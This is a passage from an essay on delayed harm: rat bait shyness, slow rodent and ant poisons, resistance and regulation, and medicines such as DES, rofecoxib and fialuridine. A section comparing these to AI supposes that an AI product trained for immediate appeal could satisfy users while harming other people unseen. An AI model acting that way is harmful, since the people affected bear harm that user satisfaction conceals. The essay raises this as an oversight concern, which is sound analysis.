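They prefer Revusky's theory of concurrent interference, which holds that a longer delay weakens the aversion only because it leaves more room for other experiences that the rat could associate with the illness. Revusky gave rats saccharin, then vinegar 15 minutes later, and made them ill an hour after that. The vinegar weakened their aversion to saccharin, and stronger vinegar weakened it more. In similar experiments, Kwok and Boakes gave rats sucrose followed by a sour, dilute acid. The acid interfered more the closer it came to the illness. Even placing rats in an unfamiliar setting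 weakened their aversion to sucrose when done immediately before the injection that made them ill.

Interference probably isn't the whole explanation. Kalat and Rozin found that longer delays weakened aversions even when rats had nothing to taste in between. Kwok and Boakes suggest that less obvious cues may still interfere, such as sounds and smells that remind rats of food. In one of their experiments, rats twice tasted an almond flavour mixed with the acid. Later, almond alone weakened the aversion to sucrose, apparently because it reminded the rats of the acid. After six such pairings, though, almond strengthened the aversion.

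### Learned safety

Kalat and Rozin proposed that delay makes a rat less ready to blame a drink for illness because the rat gradually learns that the drink is safe, not because it forgets the taste. With each hour that passes without illness, the rat treats the drink as a little safer.

In their first set of experiments, some rats drank a sugar or protein solution on one or more days, then drank it again later, half an hour before the researchers poisoned them with lithium chloride. These rats developed weaker aversions to the solution than rats that had not tasted it before that day. One earlier drink had about as much effect as three or seven, and a drink three weeks earlier had about as much as one the day before. A rat that can remember a single drink for three weeks has presumably not forgotten it after six hours.

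The second set of experiments tested learned safety against fading memory. One group of rats drank a new solution half an hour before poisoning, another drank it four hours before, and a third drank it at both times. If the four-hour group learned little aversion because its memory had faded, a second drink should have refreshed the memory, and the rats that drank twice should have learned at least as much aversion as the half-hour group. If the rats treated time without illness as evidence of safety, those that drank twice should have learned less aversion than the half-hour group, because they'd had four hours since their first taste to learn that the solution was safe.

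The rats that drank twice learned a significantly weaker aversion than the half-hour group in all four versions of the experiment, one of which used shorter intervals. Their aversion was about as weak as in the rats that drank only at the earlier time. They had five times as long to drink the solution as the half-hour group did, so more exposure to the apparent cause made them less inclined to blame it.

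Learned safety also fits an experiment by Rozin and Ree (1972), in which rats that spent the interval between taste and illness under anaesthetic could learn across longer delays than usual. An unconscious rat cannot notice that it feels well. It also encounters no competing tastes, so interference would explain the result equally well, but fading memory would not.

Perhaps the rats learn that a taste is unimportant rather than safe. Animals that have repeatedly seen a light or heard a sound without consequence are slower to connect it with a shock later, apparently because they have stopped paying attention to it. Psychologists call this latent inhibition. Kalat and Rozin accepted that the same might be true of tastes, although they saw no sign that rats ignore familiar ones. Under either explanation, an uneventful first exposure makes rats less likely to blame the food for a later illness.

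It is less clear how long that protection lasts. Kwok and Boakes found that two days' experience of the sour solution made it compete less for blame the next day, but had no detectable effect after ten days. Kalat and Rozin still found an effect after three weeks, perhaps because they measured aversion to the familiar solution itself.

Where poisons act fast, a few hours without illness are good evidence that a food is safe. Suppose that one new food in ten is poisonous, and that nine poisons in ten cause illness within four hours. If a rat is still well after four hours, the chance that the food is poisonous falls from 10% to about 1%. If only one poison in ten acts that quickly, the chance falls only to about 9%. A rat that gained confidence at a rate suited to fast poisons would badly underestimate the risk from slow ones.

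### Avoiding the bait and missing the poison

Calciferols are forms of vitamin D that kill rats in large doses. *Cholecalciferol* (Marshall, 1984), a bait maker's account of one of them, reports that the first rodents die three or four days after treatment and that the poison causes no bait shyness. Prescott, El-Amin and Smith (1992), in *Calciferols and bait shyness in the laboratory rat*, had reason to doubt the claim about bait shyness, because rats stop feeding quite soon after a dose and the poison has measurable effects on the body within a day. The researchers gave laboratory rats sublethal doses of two calciferols and found evidence of bait shyness after the rats recovered.

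Learning therefore depends on how soon the rat feels ill, not how soon it would die. When a poison takes days to kill, a rat that survives it can still learn to avoid the bait if the first symptoms come early enough.

The rats were avoiding the food that contained the poison, however, and were not detecting the poison itself, calciferol. The researchers established this by comparing calciferol fed in bait with calciferol delivered through a tube, which bypasses the mouth. Julian Rzóska had suspected as much during British research on poisoned baits in the Second World War. A rat that has learned in this way may refuse safe food that resembles the bait, and has no protection against the same poison in a different food.

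### Do rats warn one another?

Galef, Wigmore and Kennett (1983), in *A failure to find socially mediated taste aversion learning in Norway rats*, fed a new diet to some rats, made them ill with lithium chloride and put them with healthy companions. The companions did not learn to avoid the diet, even though a rat can smell on another's breath what it has been eating. This result goes against the common and plausible belief that rats warn each other about poison.

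The rats failed to connect a partner's illness with the partner's food, though they seemed to have everything they needed to do so. They could identify the diet from contact with the sick rat, and further experiments showed that rats could learn to associate such cues with their own illness. Other researchers had found that rats avoid a liquid they drank while caged with a poisoned partner, so a sick companion does affect them.

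Contact with other rats can even weaken an aversion a rat has learned for itself. In *Further evidence that Norway rats do not socially transmit learned aversions*, Galef, McQuoid and Whiskin taught rats to avoid a diet and then introduced them to poisoned rats that had eaten it. The aversion became substantially weaker. Discover's *Rats succumb to peer pressure too* describes a later experiment in which rats dropped an aversion to cinnamon-flavoured food after meeting others that had eaten it, while rats left alone kept theirs.

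In *Socially mediated attenuation of taste-aversion learning in Norway rats*, Galef found that earlier contact also makes it harder for rats to acquire an aversion in the first place. He suggests that this could protect young rats and newcomers from needless food phobias. In *Failure to find aversive marking of toxic foods by Norway rats*, Galef, Pretty and Whiskin ran five experiments to test whether rats mark toxic food as a warning, and found no evidence that they do.

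Galef was involved in all these experiments, and the published results do not all agree. Kuan and Colwill reported a socially transmitted aversion in 1997. *Demonstration of a socially transmitted flavor aversion in rats* (Galef and Whiskin, 2000) re-examined that finding in three further experiments.

It is odd that rats do not learn food aversions from one another, since red-winged blackbirds and day-old chicks do. Noble, Todd and Tuci (2001), in *Explaining social learning of food preferences without aversions*, used a computer simulation to look for an explanation. Up to 500 simulated rats searched for food, reproduced and passed on their learning strategies over more than 80 generations. The researchers varied the probability that eating a toxic food would kill a rat. At a probability of around 0.4, the rats evolved to learn both preferences and aversions from their nest-mates. Above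 0.55, they evolved to learn only preferences, as real rats do, because so few poisoned rats survived to return to the nest. Noble and colleagues acknowledge that data on wild rats do little to constrain their settings, so the simulation shows only that their explanation is possible.

Slow poisons make this way of learning more dangerous. A rat looks healthy for several days after eating anticoagulant bait, and other rats that smell its breath in that time may come to prefer the bait.

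### From the cage to the wild, and to institutions

Most of these experiments gave rats unusually favourable conditions for learning. A typical rat drank one new solution, tasted little else for some hours and then fell ill abruptly. Beck and colleagues observed that wild rats may try two new foods within half an hour, and each new food competes for the blame. The delay after which wild rats can still blame a food is therefore probably shorter than in the laboratory experiments. But wild rats usually eat very little of an unfamiliar food at first, so they are more likely to survive a fast poison and have the chance to learn.

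Learning is also harder to recognise in the field, because rats may take less bait when they have learned to avoid it or when they are dead or too ill to eat. In *Field trials of calciferol against warfarin resistant infestations of the Norway rat*, rats on some farms took bait less and less often over the first 11 days. The researchers' "probable interpretation" of the later pattern was that rats resistant to warfarin, an anticoagulant, were recovering from sublethal doses of calciferol.

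The delays in the table don't apply to institutions, whose attribution windows depend on their records and methods. The experiments do suggest mistakes to look for in regulators, though they can't show whether regulators make them. A regulator might be slow to suspect a product with a long uneventful record, and might instead blame whatever arrived most recently. It might also withdraw one product and leave the harmful ingredient on sale in another.

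Institutions can also compare exposed and unexposed groups, which the rats could not do. Smith and Roll could look for an effect at 12 hours because they had sham-exposed rats for comparison, whereas each rat could learn only from its own drink and its own illness.

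## Poison baits made to act slowly: laboratory screening and field trials

### Why fast poisons left survivors

Until the late 1940s, rat controllers relied on fast poisons such as arsenic, red squill and zinc phosphide. Hadler and Buckle (1992) explain in *Forty Five Years of Anticoagulant Rodenticides* that these all caused symptoms too soon, so a rat that had only sampled the bait could survive and become bait-shy. Hadler and Buckle both worked for companies that sold slower poisons, but Armour and Barnett, who worked for the British government, described the same behaviour.

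The usual remedy was prebaiting, in which controllers laid the food without poison for several days, then added poison once the rats were eating freely. This deliberately produced learned safety, so that a rat's first poisoned meal would be large. The method took skill and patience, and tropical farmers never widely adopted it.

Even with prebaiting, fast poisons rarely cleared a farm. *A comparative field trial, conducted without pre-treatment census baiting* (Rennison, 1976) compared three single-dose poisons on 30 Welsh farms. After five days of prebaiting, two operators laid poisoned bait for one day. The estimated kill ranged from 66% to 85%, depending on the poison and its strength. It also varied by operator. With one bait, one man killed 97% of the rats and the other, who was more cautious about where he put it, killed 71%.

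In an earlier trial, prebaiting followed by one or seven days of poison did no better than ten days of poison without prebaiting (Rennison, Hammond and Jones, 1968, *A comparative trial of norbormide and zinc phosphide against Rattus norvegicus*). The researchers treated 48 farms and eradicated the rats on only two. They thought they had stopped prebaiting too early on at least 14 farms, and that ten days had given the rats on the other farms plenty of time to start eating. Their records support this. On prebaited farms where zinc phosphide was then available for a week, rats took at least three quarters of their poisoned meals on the first day, whereas without prebaiting the number of meals doubled after the first day.

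### Why anticoagulants act late

In the winter of 1933, a Wisconsin farmer whose cattle were bleeding to death brought the biochemist Karl Paul Link a can of blood that would not clot and a load of spoiled clover hay. According to the Wisconsin Historical Society's *Dairyland Rat Poison*, Link's laboratory took six years to isolate the substance responsible, dicoumarol, and doctors began using it against blood clots in 1941. Link's team tested it on rats in 1942 and decided it would make a poor poison, largely because rodents eat so much vitamin K. A few years later, while recovering from tuberculosis, Link read about rodent control and asked his laboratory to test more than 100 related compounds. The 42nd became warfarin, which went on sale as a rat poison in 1948 and later became a standard medicine.

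British researchers noticed the same potential independently. According to Hadler and Buckle, a pest controller who could not get his usual poisons after the war approached a group studying dicoumarol, and they gave him a sample to try. The first controlled trials took place in London in 1946–47. Neither group seems to have been looking for a slow poison, but people recognised the advantages of one within about eighteen months.

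The delay follows from how blood clots. The liver uses vitamin K to make several of the proteins that blood needs to clot, called clotting factors. This use changes the vitamin into an inactive form, and an enzyme changes it back. Food alone supplies too little vitamin K to do without this recycling. Anticoagulants block the enzyme, so the liver stops making working versions of these factors. Those already in the blood keep working until they break down, and bleeding begins only when they run out.

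Because the rat is using up a reserve, eating more poison does little to hasten the symptoms. *Efficacy of rodenticide baits with decreased concentrations of brodifacoum* (Frankova, Stejskal and Aulicky, 2019) provides some evidence of this. An EU rule had barred the general public from buying the usual baits, and manufacturers responded by roughly halving the strength. The researchers gave house mice one of two brands of bait at the old or the new strength, for one day or continuously. Every mouse that ate poisoned bait died. On the first day, the groups ate on average between 8 and 32 times the dose that kills half of all mice. The group with the lowest first-day dose died soonest, after 3.8 days on average, and the group with the highest took longest, 6.4 days.

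The weaker baits also worked on two farms, where they reduced mouse activity by 95.7% and 99.8%. The researchers had no untreated farms for comparison, and they caution that the results may not apply to resistant mice or to other anticoagulants.

The same delay helps someone who knows about the poison, because it leaves time to give vitamin K, an antidote. Rached, Moriceau and colleagues (2020), in *Biomarkers Potency to Monitor Non-target Fauna Poisoning by Anticoagulant Rodenticides*, report that when pets eat bait, their owners usually notice and get them treated before any symptoms appear. The owner can act before a dog gets ill, even though the dog is no better than the rat at linking the bait to an illness several days later.

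### Leaving the bait until the last rat eats

Chemists developed a second generation of anticoagulants in the 1970s, after rats became resistant to the first. One of them, brodifacoum, was so potent that one or two days' feeding killed nearly all the rats in laboratory tests. This raised hopes that a single application would clear a farm.

*Field trials of WBA 8119 (PP 581, brodifacoum) against warfarin-resistant infestations* (Rennison and Dubock, 1978) describes a test of the idea on 12 farms near the border between England and Wales. The researchers laid brodifacoum bait for one, four or seven days, replaced it with plain wheat, and counted the places where rats were still feeding. The treatments appeared to have killed about 18%, 32% and 57% of the rats. But on four other farms, where the researchers had laid only wheat, the number of feeding places kept rising as rats got used to it.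 Some of the feeding on the poisoned farms therefore came from survivors becoming less wary of the wheat. Using the wheat-only farms to correct for this, the researchers estimated that the treatments had killed at least 41%, 51% and 68%.

These results were disappointing, since two days of the same bait had killed every rat in the laboratory. A week of baiting had worked about as well as a single application of zinc phosphide after prebaiting, which killed 71% of farm rats in an earlier trial. The slow poison worked much better when the researchers left it out for longer. On another 27 farms, they kept replacing the bait until rats stopped eating it, usually after 11 to 25 days, and cleared 26 of the farms of rats. Rats kept arriving at the remaining farm from a nearby rubbish tip.

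Some rats had evidently eaten little or no bait in the first week. Hadler and Buckle describe such rats as reluctant to start, which suggests caution. Rennison and Dubock presumed that they were low-ranking animals, kept away from the bait by dominant rats until those rats died. Neither explanation is based on observations of individual rats. The last rats still ate the bait after it had killed most of the colony, which fits the laboratory evidence that rats don't learn to avoid a food from a companion's illness.

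### A warning after the lethal meal

A rat that keeps eating after a lethal dose carries extra poison to whatever eats the rat. Klemann, Walther and colleagues (2023), in *The stop-feed effect of cholecalciferol (vitamin D3)*, tried to prevent this by adding cholecalciferol to brodifacoum bait. The amount was too small to kill the rats and was meant only to make them stop eating.

Researchers first tested cholecalciferol alone, in groups of ten laboratory rats. The rats ate the treated bait readily for two days. On the third day, two treated groups ate 50 and 62 grams, while a group given untreated bait ate 208 grams. By the fourth day, the treated groups had almost stopped eating.

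The researchers then used brodifacoum bait on four German farms, adding cholecalciferol on two of them. Because the farms had different numbers of rats, they expressed the total bait eaten as a multiple of what the rats had eaten in one day before treatment. The multiple was 6.6 and 4.8 on the farms with brodifacoum alone, and 2.7 and 2.9 on the farms with both. Rat numbers fell by more than 90% on all four farms, although 79% of the dead rats tested carried a gene for resistance to other anticoagulants. Six of the 58 rats with radio collars survived. Four farms are too few to estimate precisely how much adding cholecalciferol reduces the bait eaten, and Bayer, which makes rat poisons, supplied the bait.

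The rats on the combined bait presumably felt ill within about two days and stopped eating. On brodifacoum alone, they would not have felt ill for several days. The earlier symptoms did not save them, because they had already eaten a lethal dose. Someone who sees only the first symptoms can't tell whether it is already too late.

### A search for delay

Fire ants arrived in Alabama from abroad between about 1930 and 1940 and spread across the southern United States. *The Development of Toxic Baits* (1983), by the government entomologist David Williams, describes the search for a bait to control them. Foraging ants carry food home and share it, so a poison that killed them at once would never reach the queen. Government scientists therefore wanted a chemical that killed fewer than 15% of the ants after one day and more than 85% after 14 days. It had to do this over a tenfold range of doses,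 presumably because nobody can control how much each ant eats.

In the first test, scientists put 20 worker ants in a plastic cup, let them feed on the chemical in soybean oil for a day, and counted the dead over two weeks. Promising chemicals went on to whole laboratory colonies and then to small plots of land. Between 1958 and 1981 they evaluated 7,110 candidates. Leaving out plant extracts and special formulations, 5,730 remain, with these results:

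| Result in the first test | Chemicals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Killed too few ants | 4,927 | 86% |
| Killed too fast at high doses and too few at low doses | 466 | 8% |
| Delayed, but over less than a tenfold range of doses | 307 | 5% |
| Delayed over a 10-fold to 99-fold range | 29 | 0.5% |
| Delayed over a 100-fold range or more | 1 | 0.02% |

The last of these was mirex. Of the chemicals tested, 803 killed enough ants, and 337 of those were slow at some dose. Only 30 stayed slow across a tenfold range, about one in 190 of all the chemicals tested. Williams reports that scientists also tested 150 chemicals for pouring directly onto ant mounds, where delay was unnecessary, and more than 50 reached the public. Only two bait poisons from the much larger search had reached the public.

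Delay that holds across doses thus seems to arise rarely by chance, but people can find it by testing enough candidates and keeping the slow ones. The exact rate means little outside this programme, because the scientists did not choose their chemicals at random and other products have nothing directly comparable to a dose of ant bait. An overseer can learn more from the 466 chemicals that acted too fast at high doses. They suggest that the most heavily exposed people may sometimes show harm early, although they may not, as with the anticoagulants.

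Early results can make a slow bait look ineffective. In a recent field experiment, reported in *Effect of fast and slow-acting bait toxicants on tawny crazy ant*, Oi, Atchison and Read (2024) photographed another invasive ant feeding on a fast bait, a slow bait and plain sugar solution. Numbers on the fast bait peaked within eight hours and then dwindled, either because the ants avoided it or because they had died. The slow bait stayed about as popular as the plain sugar. The researchers also counted ants at sausage lures, and numbers around the slow bait took 30 days to fall below those in untreated areas, so a trial that ended after three weeks would have suggested that the slow bait didn't work.

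### How rat populations became resistant

Although individual rats could not learn to avoid anticoagulants, rat populations became resistant to them within about ten years. The first documented case came in 1958, during a routine trial on a Scottish pig farm, according to the Rodenticide Resistance Action Group's *Anticoagulant Resistance in the Norway Rat* (2021). Resistant rats turned up in Wales the next year. *Inheritance of Scottish-type resistance to warfarin in the Norway rat* lists later cases in Denmark, the Netherlands and the United States, which all seem to have arisen separately. Brooks and Bowerman's *Anticoagulant resistance in wild Norway rats in New York* (1973) reports resistant rats on two farms that had used anticoagulants intensively for about 20 years, but none among rats with no previous exposure.

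Natural selection can favor resistance whether a bait kills in six hours or six days, as long as the rats die before they have finished breeding. Resistant rats have a slightly different version of the enzyme that recycles vitamin K, which anticoagulants block less well. They leave more of the next generation when other rats die, even though they neither avoid the bait nor know that it is dangerous.

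Resistance also puts rats at a disadvantage, however, because the altered enzyme recycles vitamin K less efficiently. In *Warfarin resistance*, Greaves, Redfern and colleagues (1977) explain that rats with two copies of the gene need nearly 20 times the normal amount of the vitamin. From 1967 to 1975, the researchers trapped rats on Welsh border farms and tested them with warfarin. About 44% were resistant, and the proportion did not change significantly in nine years, even though many farmers were still using anticoagulants. In two valleys, the team took over rat control, used traps and other poisons, and persuaded almost all the farmers to stop using anticoagulants. The resistant share there fell from 57% in 1973 to 39% in 1975.

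Manufacturers responded with the second generation, beginning with difenacoum in 1975 and brodifacoum in 1978. Some rats are now resistant to difenacoum and bromadiolone, another second-generation compound. Laboratory measurements in RRAC's *Norway rat*, a guide from an industry committee on resistance, show much weaker resistance to brodifacoum.

### Regulators and slow harm

Poisons chosen because they acted slowly on pests also harmed other animals slowly, and the people in charge were late to recognise the harm or unable to stop it. Mirex looked like an improvement when it replaced heptachlor and dieldrin in 1962, because it was put in a bait, while the older insecticides covered the land in a long-lasting poison. Over the next 16 years, the fire ant programme treated more than 140 million acres with mirex, roughly the area of France, though the total may count some land more than once.

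In 1969, seven years into the programme, researchers raised the possibility that mirex caused cancer, the first published concern that Williams cites. Others then found that it harmed some estuarine animals and persisted in the environment. The US Environmental Protection Agency ended the programme in 1978 by cancelling mirex's registration. If the spraying was spread evenly over the programme, nearly 80 million acres of it came after the 1969 warning. Part of the difficulty was that mirex was the only chemical registered for fire ants on farmland, and its successor did not receive even conditional approval until 1980.

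In 1964, the fire ant scientists listed environmental acceptability among their requirements. But the laboratory tests that Williams describes followed ants for days or weeks, and the field tests measured what happened to ant colonies, so even perfect results could have left effects on estuaries undetected.

Anticoagulants reach wildlife mainly through poisoned rodents, which become slow and move about in daylight, so predators catch them more easily. Rached and colleagues cite surveys that found residues in 20% to 90% of foxes, birds of prey and other predators. The amount of brodifacoum in a rat's liver can take months to fall by half, although the reviewers warn that such figures describe only a slow final phase, after most of the poison has gone. Second-generation compounds work after one feed because they persist, which is probably also why they build up in predators.

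Rached and colleagues explain that laboratories can measure these anticoagulant residues in a dead bird's liver, but no agreed concentration separates harmless exposure from poisoning. Species differ in sensitivity, and one animal often carries several contaminants. Investigators have seldom been able to link a predator's death to anticoagulants, and the effects of long-term, non-lethal exposure are largely unknown. The residue figures are compatible with either very little harm to predators or a good deal of diffuse harm.

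Bait stations, boxes that keep larger animals away from the poison, have dealt mainly with the more visible problem. EU rules have required them since 2013, although amateurs are exempt, and a French veterinary poison centre saw fewer cases after the rule came in. But small wild animals can still enter the boxes, and about half of those living within 20 metres may be exposed. Predators then eat these animals as well as the poisoned rats. Kelty argues in *The Untold Story of the Rodent Bait Station* that the design of the bait station has itself ensured that poison is widely used, and that this helps explain the harm to wildlife.

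Regulators have also restricted the poisons. For almost 30 years, British controllers could not use the most potent compounds against resistant Norway rats, according to Pest Control News' *2017 Resistance Report* (2022). The EU classes anticoagulants as persistent, toxic and liable to accumulate in living things, which would normally rule them out. Frankova and colleagues explain that the EU keeps renewing their approval because nobody has found an adequate substitute. This is a late stage of the dilemma of control, in which the authorities know about the harm but depend on the poisons that cause it.

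### How far the comparison with AI goes

The designers of slow baits wanted to kill their targets, and the fire ant scientists rejected anything that acted too soon. AI developers have no such aim. Selecting for immediate appeal can still favour delayed harm, but the ant results suggest that products with delayed harm may be rare. If so, selection would need a great many candidates, or a strong link between early appeal and later damage, to favour them. Training an AI model does involve a very large number of small adjustments, though these are made to raise ratings rather than to delay harm.

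Mirex and the residues in wildlife are a better comparison in this respect, because nobody wanted to harm estuaries or birds of prey. The harm came from the same properties that made the products useful, and it affected animals that the tests did not cover. An AI product could likewise satisfy its users while harming other people, and even a perfect record of user satisfaction would not reveal the harm.

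Unlike rats, people can act on a known exposure before symptoms appear, as pet owners do. But knowing about exposure is not enough to measure the harm. Researchers have found anticoagulants in predators in many places and still can't say how many predators these poisons kill.

AI is also harder to study than poison bait. Bait contains a known chemical that enters the body by one route, so investigators know what to test a liver for and regulators know what to withdraw. A chatbot gives different answers to different people, may affect them through advice, companionship or lost practice at a skill, and leaves no residue to measure. However, its developer can log every conversation, which gives a far more detailed record of exposure than anyone has for wild owls.

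## Case histories of medicines whose harm appeared late

Doctors keep better records of exposure than pest controllers do. They write down what they prescribe, and patients who fall ill usually tell someone. Even so, the harm from the four medicines described here took between 14 months and more than 20 years to establish.

### Diethylstilbestrol

From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to try to prevent miscarriage. It was most popular between 1948 and 1955. In 1953, a controlled trial of about 1,600 women in Chicago showed that it did not work, but some American doctors kept prescribing it until 1971. By then, an estimated five to ten million mothers and children in the United States had been exposed to it.

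About one in 1,000 of the exposed daughters developed clear cell adenocarcinoma, a cancer of the vagina or cervix. According to *The effects in the human of diethylstilbestrol (DES) use during pregnancy* (1987), they were diagnosed between the ages of 7 and 35, most often between 14 and 22.

An obstetrician who prescribed DES usually saw a healthy mother and a healthy baby. When the cancer appeared, it was in the daughter, who had never knowingly taken the drug and was seeing a different doctor. Even an obstetrician who had delivered 100 exposed girls and tracked them all would have had only about a one in ten chance of ever seeing a case.

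In the late 1960s, doctors in Boston treated several young women for this cancer, which was almost unknown at their age. The epidemiologist Dick Clapp recounts that one patient told her doctor that her mother had taken DES during pregnancy, and the other doctors then asked their own patients about it. Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer (1971), in *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, tested the possible link by comparing each of eight patients with four healthy young women born at the same hospital within a few days of her. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, and none of the 32 controls' mothers had.

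The DES study was a case-control study, which starts with the illness and looks back for a cause. If DES had no connection with the cancer, the chance that all seven mothers in the study who took it would be among the eight patients' mothers is about 1 in 2.3 million. Following exposed girls from birth would have taken two decades or more and, by the rule of three, required about 3,000 girls.

Eight cases were enough to link the cancer to DES because the cancer was otherwise very rare in young women and most mothers had not taken the drug. If nine in ten mothers had taken it, at least seven of the eight patients' mothers would probably have taken it even if it were harmless. A case-control study therefore works poorly for a product that nearly everyone uses.

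The link between DES and the cancer held up as more cases were reported. Herbst (1972) obtained pregnancy histories for 66 patients' mothers, of whom 49 had taken DES or a related drug. Nine had taken unidentified drugs and eight had taken no such drug, so the cancer sometimes had another cause. The 1987 update adds that the number of cases had followed the drug's sales.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned against using DES in pregnancy in 1971, too late to prevent most of the exposure, but the warning could still help the daughters. Many of the cancers caused no symptoms at first, and Herbst recommended examining exposed girls once they reached puberty. The finding also caused some needless fear. According to *Epidemiological studies of the effects of diethylstilboestrol* (1989), people at first expected a high proportion of exposed girls to develop the cancer.

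### Rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, was a painkiller that caused fewer stomach ulcers than its rivals. More than 80 million people had taken it by the time Merck withdrew it in September 2004. It raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, which are already common among the middle-aged and elderly people who take painkillers for arthritis.

The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial Merck funded to test whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. The researchers had also planned to monitor the drug's effects on the heart. In the trial, 1,287 patients took 25 mg of rofecoxib a day and 1,299 took a placebo (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005, *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*). Experts who did not know which patients were taking the drug confirmed each heart attack, stroke or other serious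 event involving a blood clot.

| Period | Patients with events, rofecoxib | Patients with events, placebo | Rate per 100 patient-years, rofecoxib | Rate per 100 patient-years, placebo | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0–18 | 22 | 20 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1.18 (0.64–2.15) |
| Months 19–36 | 24 | 6 | 1.71 | 0.38 | 4.45 (1.77–13.32) |
| Whole trial | 46 | 26 | 1.50 | 0.78 | 1.92 (1.19–3.11) |

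A doctor with 50 patients like these on rofecoxib would have seen about three such events in four years instead of one or two, and nothing about any single event would have suggested that the drug had caused it.

Earlier trials had not settled the question either. One, VIGOR, compared a high dose of rofecoxib with the painkiller naproxen and recorded more heart attacks on rofecoxib. But naproxen might have been preventing heart attacks, or the difference might have been due to chance. Researchers then pooled 23 trials with more than 28,000 patients and found no significant increase in risk compared with a placebo or with painkillers other than naproxen. But those trials provided little more than 14,000 patient-years of data, or about six months per patient.

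Bresalier and colleagues reported that the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months, which would mean that most of the earlier trials were too short to find it. Their claim is doubtful because they chose to divide the data at 18 months after seeing the results. Only 42 patients had events before that point, so few that the confidence interval includes a doubling of risk from the start.

The large difference in the second half is also due in large part to a two-thirds fall in the placebo group's rate. If that rate had stayed at 1.13, the relative risk after 18 months would have been about 1.5 instead of 4.45. Bresalier and colleagues reported a statistical test showing that the relative risk changed over time (P = 0.01), but the journal published a correction in 2006. The version of the test that the researchers had specified gave P = 0.07, which is not statistically significant by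 the usual standard.

The trial's final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), included at least a year of follow-up after treatment for most patients. It found heart attacks, strokes or certain deaths in 59 patients in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group. The relative risk did not change much over time. The researchers concluded that the data were compatible with an early increase in risk that lasted for a year after patients stopped taking the drug. This doesn't prove that the risk began immediately, but it leaves little reason to believe that the drug was safe for the first 18 months.

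If the risk did begin early, the harm from rofecoxib was more diffuse than delayed. The two are easy to confuse because a small excess of a common illness takes time to add up. Illness rates in the trial groups may appear to separate late even if the drug was harmful from the first week.

The rofecoxib group showed earlier signs of trouble. Blood pressure had risen by the fourth week, and heart failure and related problems became more common after about five months. But blood pressure would have been a poor early indicator of heart attacks and strokes. The drug's relative risk was much the same whether a patient's blood pressure had risen a lot or a little, and adjusting for blood pressure only reduced the overall relative risk from 1.92 to 1.87.

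### Fialuridine

In spring 1993, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began giving the experimental drug fialuridine to patients with chronic hepatitis B, a viral infection of the liver. It planned to treat them for six months, whereas patients in earlier trials had taken the drug for two to four weeks. The Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995) reports that the trial seemed to go well for the first eight weeks, with fairly mild side effects and a sharp fall in the amount of virus in the patients' blood.

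*Hepatic Failure and Lactic Acidosis Due to Fialuridine (FIAU)* (McKenzie, Fried and colleagues, 1995) describes a trial of fialuridine in which one of the 15 patients suddenly developed liver failure in the 13th week, 17 days after he had stopped taking the drug. The investigators halted the trial the next day, but six more patients became severely ill. Five of the seven died, and the other two survived after liver transplants.

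One of those who died was a 52-year-old man whom the investigators examined on the day they halted the trial. He had no new complaints and his liver was still working well, according to the Institute of Medicine. His liver failed over the next two weeks, and he died on 16 July from damage that had become irreversible while he still seemed well.

Fialuridine resembles a building block of DNA. The drug worked because a virus that uses it by mistake has trouble copying itself. But human cells can also build it into the DNA of their mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a cell's energy. The harm was probably delayed because existing mitochondria keep working for a while. When they fail, lactic acid builds up in the blood and fat in the liver. In *The utility of a differentiated preclinical liver model, HepaRG cells*, researchers gave the drug to human liver cells in the laboratory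 and detected mitochondrial damage only after two weeks of dosing. Fialuridine can remain in a patient's DNA after treatment stops, which may be why patients kept getting worse.

Liver enzymes in the blood, the usual warning sign of liver damage, were little help. Injured liver cells release these enzymes, but they also rise when a patient's immune system starts to clear hepatitis B. The investigators therefore took a rise as a sign that treatment was working and deliberately left it out of their rules for reducing the dose. In some of the fatal cases, the enzymes barely rose.

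Patients had also died after the earlier trials, but the investigators attributed those deaths to the patients' other serious illnesses or to other drugs they had taken. One man finished a 28-day course, later had his gall bladder removed, and died of liver failure four months after the course ended. The Institute of Medicine now considers his the first clear death from fialuridine. The investigators had discussed his case at length but did not conclude that the drug was the cause. Remembering it helped them recognise what was happening in June 1993.

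Animal tests had not revealed the danger either. Xu, Nishimura and colleagues (2014), in *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice*, note that mice showed no significant abnormalities after 90 days on 200 times the higher dose in the fatal trial. Rats later survived ten weeks on about 2,000 times that trial dose. One likely reason is that human mitochondria, unlike those of mice, contain a protein that carries the drug inside. When Xu and colleagues gave a very high dose to mice whose livers were mostly human cells, all were ill by the third day. Ordinary mice tolerated the same dose for two weeks.

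Some of the animal tests were also too short. Woodchucks carry a similar virus, and a study that stopped giving them fialuridine after 28 days produced no clear warning. The Institute of Medicine describes a later experiment, begun after the fatal trial, in which researchers gave woodchucks the drug for 12 weeks. After four weeks the treated animals showed no effects, but all of them died or had to be put down between days 78 and 111.

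Only a few dozen people outside the final trial had taken fialuridine, so it did not harm the general public. But the investigators could have exposed fewer people at once. Ten of the 15 patients started treatment within a month, without the usual pause to watch for side effects. If those ten had started one at a time, a month apart, only four would have begun treatment by the time the first fell ill, and only two would have taken the drug for more than eight weeks.

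Whether anyone was to blame is disputed. An NIH panel called the deaths "an unavoidable accident", according to BioCentury's *NIH's like-it-or-not views on FIAU* (1994), while the FDA formally warned the investigators and companies that they had broken reporting and trial rules. The consumer group Public Citizen complained that the FDA had avoided asking exactly how the deaths could have been prevented. The Institute of Medicine found no negligence. It compared the deaths in each trial with the number expected from the patients' illnesses and found a convincing excess only in the final trial. Counting deaths would therefore not have prevented the disaster, but that is not a reason against starting patients more gradually.

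### Thalidomide

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957. It sold well in dozens of countries, partly because people who took large overdoses survived. Doctors also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. If a woman took it between roughly the 20th and 36th day after conception, her baby could be born with severely shortened or missing limbs, or damage to the ears, heart or other organs.

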